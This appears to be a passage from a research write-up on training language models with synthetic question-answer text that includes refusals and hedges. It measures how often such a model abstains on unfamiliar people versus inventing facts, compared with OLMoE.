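| Outside, with a title that never appears in the synthetic text | 74.2 | 11.9 | 55.2 | 77.5 |

The last row comes closest to a test on held-out people. About half of the subjects outside the seed list appeared somewhere in the synthetic text, though often only as part of another name.

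A fifth of the questions in the synthetic text call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because the researchers expected that a model trained only on confident answers would learn to always answer. Zucchet and colleagues trained their model without such examples, and it became overconfident about held-out people. Kang and colleagues changed how models responded to unfamiliar questions by changing the answers in the fine-tuning data. These results suggest that developers' choices partly determine whether a model invents an answer when it lacks a fact.

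The comparison with OLMoE is weaker evidence for this than the abstention rates suggest. OLMoE's training data, about 5 trillion tokens, probably included many of the subjects outside the seed list. Since 81 per cent of its checkable statements about them were correct, there was often little reason for it to abstain. The two models also differ in total size and in how they were trained.

The seed list may also make unfamiliar subjects easier to recognise, because the synthetic text covers a subject either in many questions or barely at all. Web text also covers subjects to every degree in between, so a model trained on it with the same share of cautious answers might more often use them for the wrong questions.

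The seed-list model also did not always abstain at the right times. It declined to describe a fifth of the subjects in the seed list. It may not have stored facts about some of them, since training covered less than one full pass through the text, but it may also have abstained on subjects whose facts it could have recalled. Outside the list, it still described a third of the subjects, and 38 per cent of its checkable statements about them were false.

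Researchers could isolate the effect of the cautious examples by training a second model on the same public dataset without those examples, then asking both models about the 302 subjects whose titles never appear in the dataset.
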